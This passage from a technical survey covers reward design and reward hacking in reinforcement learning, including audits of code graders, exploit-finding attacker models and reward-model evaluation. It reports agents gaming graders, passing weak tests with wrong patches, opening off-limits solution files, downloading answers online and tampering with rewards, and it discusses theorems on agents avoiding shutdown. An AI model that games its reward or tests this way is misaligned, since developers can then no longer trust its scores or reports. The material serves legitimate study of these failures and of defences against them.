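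Nine of the ten rewards were described in enough detail to compare two runs, one where the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Under seven of the nine, the run that crashed scored higher than the run that stayed parked.

The third check calculates how much risk a reward permits. Suppose arriving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A trip that succeeds with probability p is worth 10p − 50(1 − p) on average, which equals 0 at p = 5/6, or five completed trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car averages more than 55 kilometres per crash. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million.

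Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

These faults are serious, but they don't prove that the trained cars would crash on purpose, because arriving safely can still earn the most under a reward that ranks a crash above parking. The fault matters most when arriving is unlikely or impossible, as for Gu's car on a permanently blocked road. Knox and colleagues also calculated the returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, and discounting can reverse such a comparison, as in the boat example. Since all nine rewards failed the risk check, we can't tell from the survey whether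 rewards that pass it produce safer cars.

One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that an untrained policy would learn never to move. The calculation for quitting early shows how this can happen. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value during training.

Their check for loopholes suggests a good way to build the list of exploits. The designer takes a run that contains bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two runs. For the boat, that means replacing the first move back to A with a move to the finish. The bad runs can come from an earlier version of the system or from a similar system.

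Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had already removed them, since all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and training time the designer used.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), describes similar faults. Many rewards give the same penalty for a slow scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Others measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. The survey calls for a standard framework for validating rewards.

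### A program that looks for exploits

Audie Leon Sheridan, who publishes as audieleon, wrote the program *goodhart* to automate comparisons like these. The designer enters the size of each reward, whether it comes once or on every step, the length of a run, γ and other settings. The program then applies 44 rules, of which 19 concern the reward, 13 the training settings and 4 the network architecture. The other 8 warn about kinds of failure that the program cannot detect.

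For the boat race that inspired the toy example, the program values the loop at 800 and the goal at 100, and reports a critical fault. It also reports one for a goal worth 1, a step penalty of 0.01 and a limit of 500 steps, with the message that death beats survival by a factor of 9.6. That command gives only those three numbers, so the program has to assume how far away the goal is and whether the agent can die. The warning is reasonable for a beginner agent that can die early, but would be a false alarm if the agent cannot end the run.

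Sheridan links 24 of the 44 rules to theorems checked in Lean, but the links vary in strength.

| Link to a theorem | Rules | What Lean has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13 | the program's test is an instance of the theorem |
| Extended | 7 | the theorem covers the core, and the program adds discounting and thresholds |
| Motivated | 4 | the theorem explains why the problem matters, but the test is a rule of thumb |

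The first release had 40 rules and 17 links, nine of them direct, so the proofs cover more of the program than they did.

Even a direct link proves only that the conclusion follows from what the designer entered. The designer has to label each reward, including whether it is intentional and whether the agent can collect it without acting. For the boat race, the program can find the loop only if someone has specified that the power-ups reappear after the boat collects them. A designer who has thought of that is already close to finding the exploit. The program may still help by prompting the designer to think about it.

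Sheridan lists several kinds of failure that the program cannot catch:

- exploits of a physics simulator, such as a robot hooking its legs together to slide along
- goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different goal that happened to earn reward in training
- gaming of a learned reward model
- missing reward terms
- changes in the task as agents train against each other
- faults in scores computed over a whole run, such as the Sharpe ratio in finance, which compares an investment's return with its risk

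The third item alone excludes much of what could go wrong when a developer trains a chatbot.

*Reward Failure Dataset* (Sheridan, 2026) encodes 213 rewards from 134 papers in the program's format. Of these, 135 are documented failures and 78 worked as intended. The dataset's description gives neither a hit rate (the share of failures the program flags) nor a false-alarm rate (the share of sound rewards it flags). Anyone could calculate both, because each entry records whether the reward worked and how many critical faults the program found.

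Those rates would probably overstate how well the program performs on a new reward. Whoever encoded the entries could already know what had gone wrong, and would naturally include the detail that caused it. Also, 66 of the entries are the program's own built-in examples, and the dataset has a label for "unverified folklore". There are only 78 sound rewards, so even if the program flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be nearly 4%.

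A fairer test would have people encode rewards before anyone knew how training would turn out, then train on every reward, whether or not it passed. This would give the likelihood ratio for a pass. Until someone does this, a critical fault is a good reason to check the arithmetic by hand, but a pass does little more than rule out the faults the rules cover.

### Verifying a reward as a state machine

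Designers can also run a model checker on the reward code itself. In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues wrote the reward for a simulated racing car as six state machines, with 21 states in total, that track conditions including the car's position on the road, its speed and any damage. The model checker UPPAAL, which Gu also used, then tests whether stated properties hold for every combination of sensor values, rounded to a grid. When a property fails, UPPAAL produces a counterexample.

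One property requires the reward for speed on a straight road to be negative whenever the car is more than 10 km/h below its target. Mallozzi and colleagues report that such checks helped them fix mistakes in their reward functions, but don't say how many. Their software then translates the verified model into the program that gives rewards during training, which avoids errors from doing this by hand.

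A second property was meant to guarantee a positive total reward when the car is undamaged, in the centre of the road and within 10 km/h of its target speed. As printed, the formula also requires the car to be more than 10 km/h below the target. If the two speed conditions measure the same error, no state satisfies both, so the property is vacuously true for any reward. The extra condition may just be a misprint.

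The car learned to complete 20 laps in 2.1 hours with the new reward, compared with 3.4 hours with a benchmark reward. With other cars on the track, the difference was smaller (12.0 hours versus 13.1), and the car spent more of its time stuck. The new reward also contained more terms than the benchmark, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification.

Properties like these concern the reward at a single moment, but many exploits depend on the total over a run. For example, the boat's proxy gives a positive reward for moving towards the finish and never for moving away. A model checker would confirm both properties, but shuttling would still earn a higher total reward than finishing at γ = 0.99.

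### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

A designer may not know which exploits to list but may have recordings of varied behaviour. People can rank those runs, and the designer can check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It is

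(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)],

where P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example uses the same driving returns as above: 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. They add a gamble that arrives 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, which is worth 4 on average. The gamble therefore scores higher than staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based bonuses don't affect the coefficient in tasks that never end, provided the runs in each pair start from the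 same distribution of states.

The coefficient can be computed without the true reward, but it reflects only the runs in the sample. At γ = 0.99, the boat's proxy correctly ranks a direct finish above a slow finish and both above idling, so the coefficient on those three runs is 1. Adding a run that shuttles lowers it to 0.18.

In a larger sample, the coefficient can be high even when the reward ranks an exploit first. Suppose a reward ranks 19 ordinary runs exactly as people would, but places above them one exploit that people would rank last. Only 19 of the 190 pairs disagree, so the coefficient is 0.8. The designer should therefore look at the runs the reward ranks highest as well as the average agreement.

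Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who chose the better of two reward functions for a small grid task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time with only the reward functions, and 93% of the time with the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's evaluation measure, so it had none of the errors or gaps that a person's ranking would have.

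In a second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had judged which landing was better in each of 148 pairs of runs. All the participants saw the returns of both runs in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

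This evidence is useful because it measures the result of training, but it is uncertain because there were only 11 participants and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Participants changed the weights more than 40 times on average, so they had many chances to tune the reward to the labelled runs. The results suggest that any such tuning did not cancel the benefit, at least with 148 pairs and eight fixed reward terms.

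The coefficient did less well in a more complex setting. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write ten reward functions at a time for a racing game. They kept the five with the highest coefficients, trained an agent on each, and had a vision-language model choose between the agents. The coefficient predicted those choices clearly better than chance only when it was based on about 100 earlier preferences. Their main experiment had collected at most 40, so filtering by the coefficient probably contributed little to its results.

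Even the threshold of 100 may be optimistic, because the preferences used to calculate the coefficient came from the same set of 400 used to test it. The vision-language model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%), so poor labels are probably not the main explanation.

The same experiment offers some evidence on distances between rewards. Each generated reward was compared with the one experts had designed for a champion-level agent. How closely the two correlated was only weakly related to how well the agent trained on the generated reward raced (a correlation of −0.18 with finishing position, where lower is better). Some generated rewards also produced agents that beat the one trained on the expert reward, so rejecting every reward unlike the expert one could have discarded good candidates.

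### Incentives that depend on structure

A causal influence diagram can show some incentives before anyone calculates a return. It has nodes for the agent's decisions, the reward and other quantities, with arrows showing what affects what. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a quantity only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that quantity to the reward. If such a chain exists, the agent has the incentive for at least one choice of numbers for the diagram.

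For a coding agent, one chain might run from its actions to the program, the test results, and then the reward. Another might run from its actions to the test files, the test results, and then the reward, so editing the tests could increase the reward. Making the test files read-only removes the first arrow in the second chain, and with it any incentive to edit them, so the designer doesn't need to know how much editing would increase the reward.

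Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used these diagrams to study reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Suppose an agent could rewrite that function to give 100 points for doing nothing. Rewriting it and then doing nothing would earn 100 under the new function but 0 under the current one, so the agent gains nothing by the plan. This remedy does not stop an agent from tampering with the information that the function receives, as the tomato-watering robot in the sprinkler did without changing its reward function.

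If the diagram is complete, finding no harmful chain is strong evidence against a problem, but a forgotten arrow can invalidate the result. A harmful chain is weaker evidence of a problem, because almost any agent that can edit files has some route to its own score, and the diagram doesn't show whether that route yields more reward than the task or whether the agent will find it during training.

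In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep the agent's options open. Suppose one door leads to permanent shutdown, another leads to a room where the agent can choose any of three other permanent outcomes, and the four outcomes are randomly assigned different rewards. With γ close to 1, the second door is best whenever the highest reward is among the three, which happens three quarters of the time.

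Critics of this result point out that designers don't choose rewards at random and that training may not produce an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli partly answered the second objection in 2022 by extending the result to many decision procedures that are not optimal. Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that, under simplifying assumptions, trained agents are also likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. In 2024 the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumed that desires are chosen at random and found some bias towards keeping options open, but he argued that this and related biases give only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

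The theorem has little use as a check on a particular reward. Its conclusion depends on the environment and on a whole collection of rewards, so it is the same for a good reward as for a bad one in that environment. A designer who has the reward and the map can calculate the best policy. For the boat's true reward, that policy is to finish, which ends the run and gives up every other option.

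## Auditing automatic graders for wrong answers they accept

A test suite that provides the reward is software, so a program or a language model can search for wrong answers that pass it. The designer then doesn't have to think of every exploit by hand.

Developers call training on such graders reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and often use GRPO for it. This training works at a very large scale because nobody has to read the answers. But a finite set of tests can't cover every input, so some wrong programs pass.

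Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests check 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is an accepted error, because it passes all three tests but gets 1900 wrong. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

### Why accepted errors don't average out

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random noise in a verifier from systematic errors. The chance of a wrong score under random noise depends only on whether the answer is right, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on the problem and on what the answer contains. A verifier that randomly flips 10% of its scores would pass the incorrect leap-year program one time in ten, whereas the three tests pass it every time. If the tests themselves are correct, they can wrongly pass a program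 but never wrongly fail one.

Random noise does surprisingly little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems. With probability p, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage A in the group, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)·A − p·A = (1 − 2p)·A.

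At p = 0.2, the signal is 60% as strong but still favours the right answers. At every noise rate tested up to 20%, models scored within 1 percentage point of those trained without noise, although the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Scores dropped substantially at 40%. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, and they note that such noise does not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

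*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of noisy verifiers based on one number, J, which is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. When J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and noise mainly affects how long that takes. When J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

This is reassuring for a test suite as a whole, because almost any suite passes right answers more often than wrong ones, but it is less reassuring for a particular wrong program. The leap-year tests always give the divisible-by-4 program the same score as a correct one, so training on that score doesn't favor the correct program.

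Suppose a model initially writes the correct program 10% of the time, the divisible-by-4 program 60% of the time, and programs that fail the tests 30% of the time. If training eliminates the failures and raises the other two in proportion, the model then writes the correct program 14% of the time and the wrong one 86%. The proxy return rises from 0.7 to 1, but the true return rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. Most of the gain in proxy return comes from the wrong program, though this isn't reward hacking in the strict sense because the true return has not fallen.

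### How an audit works

An audit looks for accepted errors before training. For code, it has four steps:

1. Generate candidate answers, either by sampling the model that is about to be trained or by asking another model to write wrong answers that pass.
2. Run each candidate against the real tests, in the same environment that training will use, and keep those that pass.
3. Compare each survivor with a reference solution. If the code is the same apart from spacing and comments, the candidate is simply correct.
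4. Run the remaining candidates and the reference on further inputs, and record any difference in behaviour.

For the leap-year task, the fourth step would expose the wrong program as soon as one of the further inputs was 1900.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) applied this procedure to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests and a reference patch, the one that fixed the bug. The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Another model then wrote scripts that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran each script twice on the reference to find and discard inputs whose results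 varied by chance.

Of the 127 patches that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, 25 passed, on 14 different tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch matched the reference fix. The graders for the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, each accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference. Without comparing patches to the reference, all 14 tasks would have been counted, giving a rate of 28.6%.

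False alarms became more common when the attacker could not see the reference fix. In three runs with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the passing "exploits" were the reference fix. When a bug needs only a small fix, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong, since many bugs have several valid fixes. A stricter count includes only patches that differ from the reference on an input the bug report describes. By that count, Claude Sonnet 4 found accepted errors in 8.2% of tasks.

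Designers can also search for wrongly accepted answers without using a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) fuzzes verifiers for mathematical answers, structured data and simple code by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs. It compares each verifier containing a realistic bug with a stricter version. The wrongly accepted answers formed patterns that a simple search could find, so an optimiser could find them too.

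Mutation means taking a correct output and spoiling it in a known way. Rajan made 780 spoiled outputs for 40 scientific tasks, for example by rescaling numbers or replacing them with missing values, and ran the real graders on them. Five graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. An attacking agent, given an hour per task, finished testing four of these five graders and got past none of them. Mutation finds tolerances that are too loose and outputs that the grader never checks, whereas attackers look for shortcuts.

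### The rate depends on the attacker

Rajan repeated the SWE-bench audit with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same instructions. The figures for this model are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Tasks where the difference is on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

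The tests were identical in all three rows, so a "hackability rate" depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Unlike the presence of a cycle in a list of preferences, it is not a fixed property of the specification. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found accepted errors in 28 or 29 tasks in each run, but in 35 different tasks over the three runs combined.

In these results, a pass against a weak attacker is little evidence that a suite is good. A suite counts as bad here if Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat it in any of the three runs with the reference visible, which makes 35 suites bad and 14 good. Claude Sonnet 4 beat only 11 suites, so at least 24 of the 35 bad ones passed its audit. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore at most 1 / (24/35), or about 1.46, even assuming that all 14 good suites passed. A pass raises the chance that a suite is good from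 29% to at most 37%. "Good" means only that the suite withstood the stronger attacker, which is easier to establish than a good result from training.

Neither attacker is a perfect stand-in for the model in training. That model will not have access to the reference patch, so the higher rates may overstate what it will find. But it may get thousands of attempts and can improve as it goes.

Rajan also tested whether models do better on tasks with weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed the tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap is weak evidence of widespread cheating, because it was almost as large (27.1 points) for all tasks the attacker had passed in any way, including with a correct fix. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass.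 Combining the three attacker runs left some evidence of an additional effect from weak tests, but it was modest.

Inspecting answers that a test suite accepted from models doing ordinary work shows directly what the suite has rewarded. Rajan examined 873 accepted patches from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input that the task described, and a reviewing model classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. With two other model reviews included, the estimates ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. In a newer public dataset from Nvidia, the rate was 2.3%.

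In practice, graders can accept wrong answers much less often than the share of exploitable tasks suggests. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, an attacker got a wrong patch past the tests on 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, reviewing models confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Both counts are minimums because a review can miss errors.

### Repairing the tests

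After finding a wrong answer that the grader accepts, the designer can add a test that rejects it, but the reference solution must still pass. For the leap-year task, a test requiring that 1900 is not a leap year meets both conditions. A test requiring that 2100 is a leap year would reject the correct program.

Language models often write tests that reject correct answers. Rajan had a model write tests to block the exploits found by Claude Sonnet 4, then ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. The causes included importing code from the wrong place and requiring the opposite of what the documentation described. Training on a suite with such tests would penalize correct answers.

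A model acting as judge did not reliably catch bad repairs. Across four versions of the procedure, running the tests could check 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and only 31 were right. In 14 of the wrong verdicts, the test failed on the reference, and in the other 16 it passed on both the reference and the exploit. In the version that gave the cleanest comparison, the judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

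Running every new test on both the reference and the exploit avoids these errors and takes little effort compared with training. Using this check, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. For the other 34, no test the model wrote both accepted the reference and rejected the exploit.

A grader can still accept wrong answers after a thorough repair. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled.

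### What happens when a model trains on a leaky suite

None of this shows that accepting wrong answers makes the trained model worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this directly by training the same models on the same problems with two different test suites. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the analysis before collecting the data.

The problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. One group of training runs used those tests as the reward, and the other used MBPP+, a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems, the random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang ran each version with five seeds on each of three small models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

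Before training, Zhang audited the original tests by drawing 16 answers per problem from each model. A problem's leakiness was the share of answers that failed the larger suite, among those that passed the original tests. If 10 of the 16 answers passed the original tests and 4 of those 10 failed the larger suite, the leakiness was 0.4.

The audit was good at predicting which problems would have wrong answers rewarded in training. The table compares each problem's leakiness with the share of its answers rewarded during training that failed the larger suite. The second row gives the difference in that share between problems the audit flagged as leaky and the rest.

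| | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and accepted errors in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra accepted errors on flagged problems, in percentage points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of accepted errors that were genuinely wrong code | 48% | 45% | 63% |

For the Qwen model, 45.9% of the rewarded answers to flagged problems failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% for the other problems. The correlation was nearly the same after Zhang controlled for problem difficulty.

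But the leaky tests did almost no measurable damage to the model's ability. On 292 held-out problems, the Qwen model trained with the larger suite passed only 0.20 percentage points more often than the one trained with the original tests. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The other two models also stayed within the limit overall, though the Llama results on the MBPP problems alone were too imprecise to show this.

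During training, however, the Qwen model earned 8.37 percentage points more reward with the original tests than with the larger suite. A developer watching only the training reward would have thought the leaky original tests were producing a much better model.

Zhang says the audit predicts "exposure, not final damage". It showed on which problems the grader would reward wrong answers, but a high audit score did not mean that the model would turn out worse.

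The strong correlation is less impressive than it looks because the audit and the later measurement use the same two test suites, and because training changed these small models only slightly. The Qwen models improved by less than 3 points on new problems. When a model hardly changes, its errors before training are a good guide to its errors during training, so the correlation could well be lower in a long training run that changes the model a great deal.

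Like the distances between rewards, the audit needs a better reference to compare against, in this case a stronger test suite. It is most useful when that suite is too slow or expensive to run on every answer, or when the designer has to decide which tests to repair first. About half of the wrong answers the grader accepted came from only 18 of the 250 problems.

An audit score of zero does not show that a problem's tests are sound. If only 4 of 16 answers pass the original tests and all 4 also pass the larger suite, the true share of wrong answers among those the original tests accept could still be as high as 60%. Training later revealed accepted wrong answers on 74 problems that the audit had scored at zero.

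The larger suite was also sometimes wrong. When Zhang examined all 2,821 accepted errors from the Qwen runs, just under half were actually wrong programs. In most of the rest, the larger suite was at fault or a sound program ran out of time. For one problem, 48 of the 102 extra tests required a wrong answer because the reference solution used to generate them had a bug.

### Why the leak did so little harm

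Zhang's evidence suggests that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong was near its long-run level from the first training steps. For 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error, the same wrong output was at least as common in the untrained models' accepted answers as in the trained models'. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the models had not settled on one trick.

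The way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain this. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that the grader accepts, the two get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. It favours wrong programs only if every passing answer in the group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. The errors were also specific to their problems, so learning to write the divisible-by-4 program doesn't help a model pass the tests for sorting a list.

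Four hundred steps might have been too few for an exploit to develop, so Zhang did new training runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models. The share of groups in which all the passing answers were wrong did not grow in either. The experiment was sensitive enough to make this convincing for DeepSeek, but for Llama it had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

The one sign of harm was that the Qwen model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on 47 of the new problems, which the audit had also flagged as leaky. Zhang found this only after looking at the data, and five problems accounted for 60% of the difference. The DeepSeek models showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction, so the finding may well be due to chance.

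The result is good evidence about small models writing short functions, but weak evidence about anything much larger. Zhang found no signs of deliberate cheating in the accepted programs. A more capable agent with access to files and a network can find exploits that work on many tasks at once, and training is far more likely to reinforce those. Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this more general kind, and some of their models collapsed. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the initial rate of hacking does not by itself determine when hacking takes over.

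### What developers found in large training runs

Developers of larger models now audit their graders both before training and afterwards. Xiaomi describes its procedure in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. A coding agent attempts each programming task four times. An auditing agent then reads the attempts, works out what a correct solution requires, and compares its verdict with the reward. If an attempt passes but the auditing agent considers it wrong, this suggests that the tests are too weak. If an attempt fails but the agent considers it correct, this suggests that they are too strict. For tasks with a reference patch, the tests must also give the same results in eight repeated runs.

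Xiaomi then used a "hack agent" to look for exploits in the prepared environments. It found many that the developers had not seen in earlier training. They kept fixing the exploits and rerunning the agent until it could not find a successful one in any environment.

During training, the share of runs with confirmed hacking stayed below 2%, but each training step used about 25,000 runs, so that rate would allow up to 500 confirmed cases per step. The low rate also can't be credited to the screening alone. In many of the coding tasks, another grader looked for hacking during training and set the reward of confirmed cases to zero, which would discourage hacking even in environments where it was possible.

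*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for audits before training. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. They had audited the environments before launch but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Many of the fixes were for ordinary faults unrelated to cheating. The table shows some of the main kinds, and one environment can appear in several rows.

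| Fault | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed part of the reference answer | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A program meant to be built from scratch passed the work to an existing tool | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from its surroundings | 14 |

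Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", since many kinds of fault were first found in training runs rather than in code reviews. Some were in public environments that other developers use. In one coding collection from the MiMo project, 519 of 2,698 tasks still contained the solution, although these may not be the tasks that Xiaomi's hack agent had cleared.

Blocking one way to get the solutions sometimes led agents to find another. After the team removed the solutions from one set of environments, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded them from the internet. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. An audit that stops after confirming that the solutions were removed would miss the downloads.

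A designer could have caught the trivial answers before training with very little work. In one environment, the expected result for 93% of the visible cases of one type was for the agent's program to report a failure. Programs that always reported failure scored 0.71 to 0.76 overall, while the best honest program scored 0.37. Scoring such cases by J removes this advantage, because a program that accepts everything or rejects everything accepts valid and invalid cases at the same rate and so has a J of 0. Zarov and colleagues now check that programs giving constant or empty answers score about zero.

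The way developers choose training tasks can make accepted wrong answers more common. They often drop problems that a model never solves, because GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, warns that selecting by reward or pass rate can favour exploits. A problem too hard to solve honestly will pass the filter if the model sometimes cheats on it. Its developers therefore apply the same safeguards to task selection as to training. They attribute most of the hacking they saw to faults in the task data and graders. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar mix of prepared environments, restrictions during runs and audits of the results.

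### Scoring an audit with planted exploits

Nobody knows how many faults there were in total, so the 305 fixes do not show how good the earlier audits were. One way to measure an audit is to plant some faults on purpose and count how many it finds.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made such a count possible by adding known exploits to existing tasks. They also added code that records any use of an exploit, so no human reader or judging model is needed to detect it. Their first version used a collection of text games, with added exploits such as a hidden solution file or a bug in the rules. Across 12 models, agents used a planted exploit in 17.2% of runs on average.

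Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did the same for 89 programming and command-line tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder marked as off-limits and used software to record any access to them. They call the method "sound but not complete" because every recorded access really happened, but agents may also cheat without opening the folder.

Both studies measured how often agents cheat, but their environments can also be used to test an audit. A simple audit would run an ordinary agent once on each task and look for cheating. With no added warning against hacking, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. An audit using GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have missed the leak in 65.5% of tasks. Even if the audit never raised a false alarm, a task without a leak would be only about 1.5 times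 as likely to pass as a task with one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.655). An agent told to search for exploits would presumably find more.

The same idea gives a rough estimate of how many natural faults remain. If an audit finds 4 of 10 planted faults and 12 natural ones, its hit rate is about 40%. There are then probably about 30 natural faults in total, with 18 still undiscovered. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the natural ones. A designer who plants only obvious faults will overestimate the audit's hit rate and underestimate how many faults remain.

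A good score on one kind of exploit may not carry over to another. Roth and colleagues compared four models on their command-line tasks and on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and an agent can pass only by cheating. GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the command-line tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. An auditor that finds every exposed solution file might still miss tests that are too weak, so the planted faults need to include both kinds of flaw.

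## Scoring a learned reward model before using it

A test suite can't judge whether a condolence note is tactful. For tasks like this, developers use a reward model. The network, usually an adapted language model, gives each response a score r. For each pair of responses that people have compared, training reduces the loss

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the choice people made. It is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

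Developers then measure the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by pairing each right response with three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The best reward model in the paper scored 84.1%.

The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy on it, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this prohibitively expensive. Measuring the reward model's accuracy costs much less, but is useful as a check only to the extent that accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be.

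### Accuracy changes with the policy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training on a smaller proxy model often made the gold score rise and then fall, as in Goodhart's law. Larger reward models and more data reduced this over-optimisation but did not remove it.

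*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model has five possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 |

With the usual KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(proxy reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β allows more optimisation. The last column below gives the proxy's accuracy on pairs of different outputs drawn from the policy at that stage.

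| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
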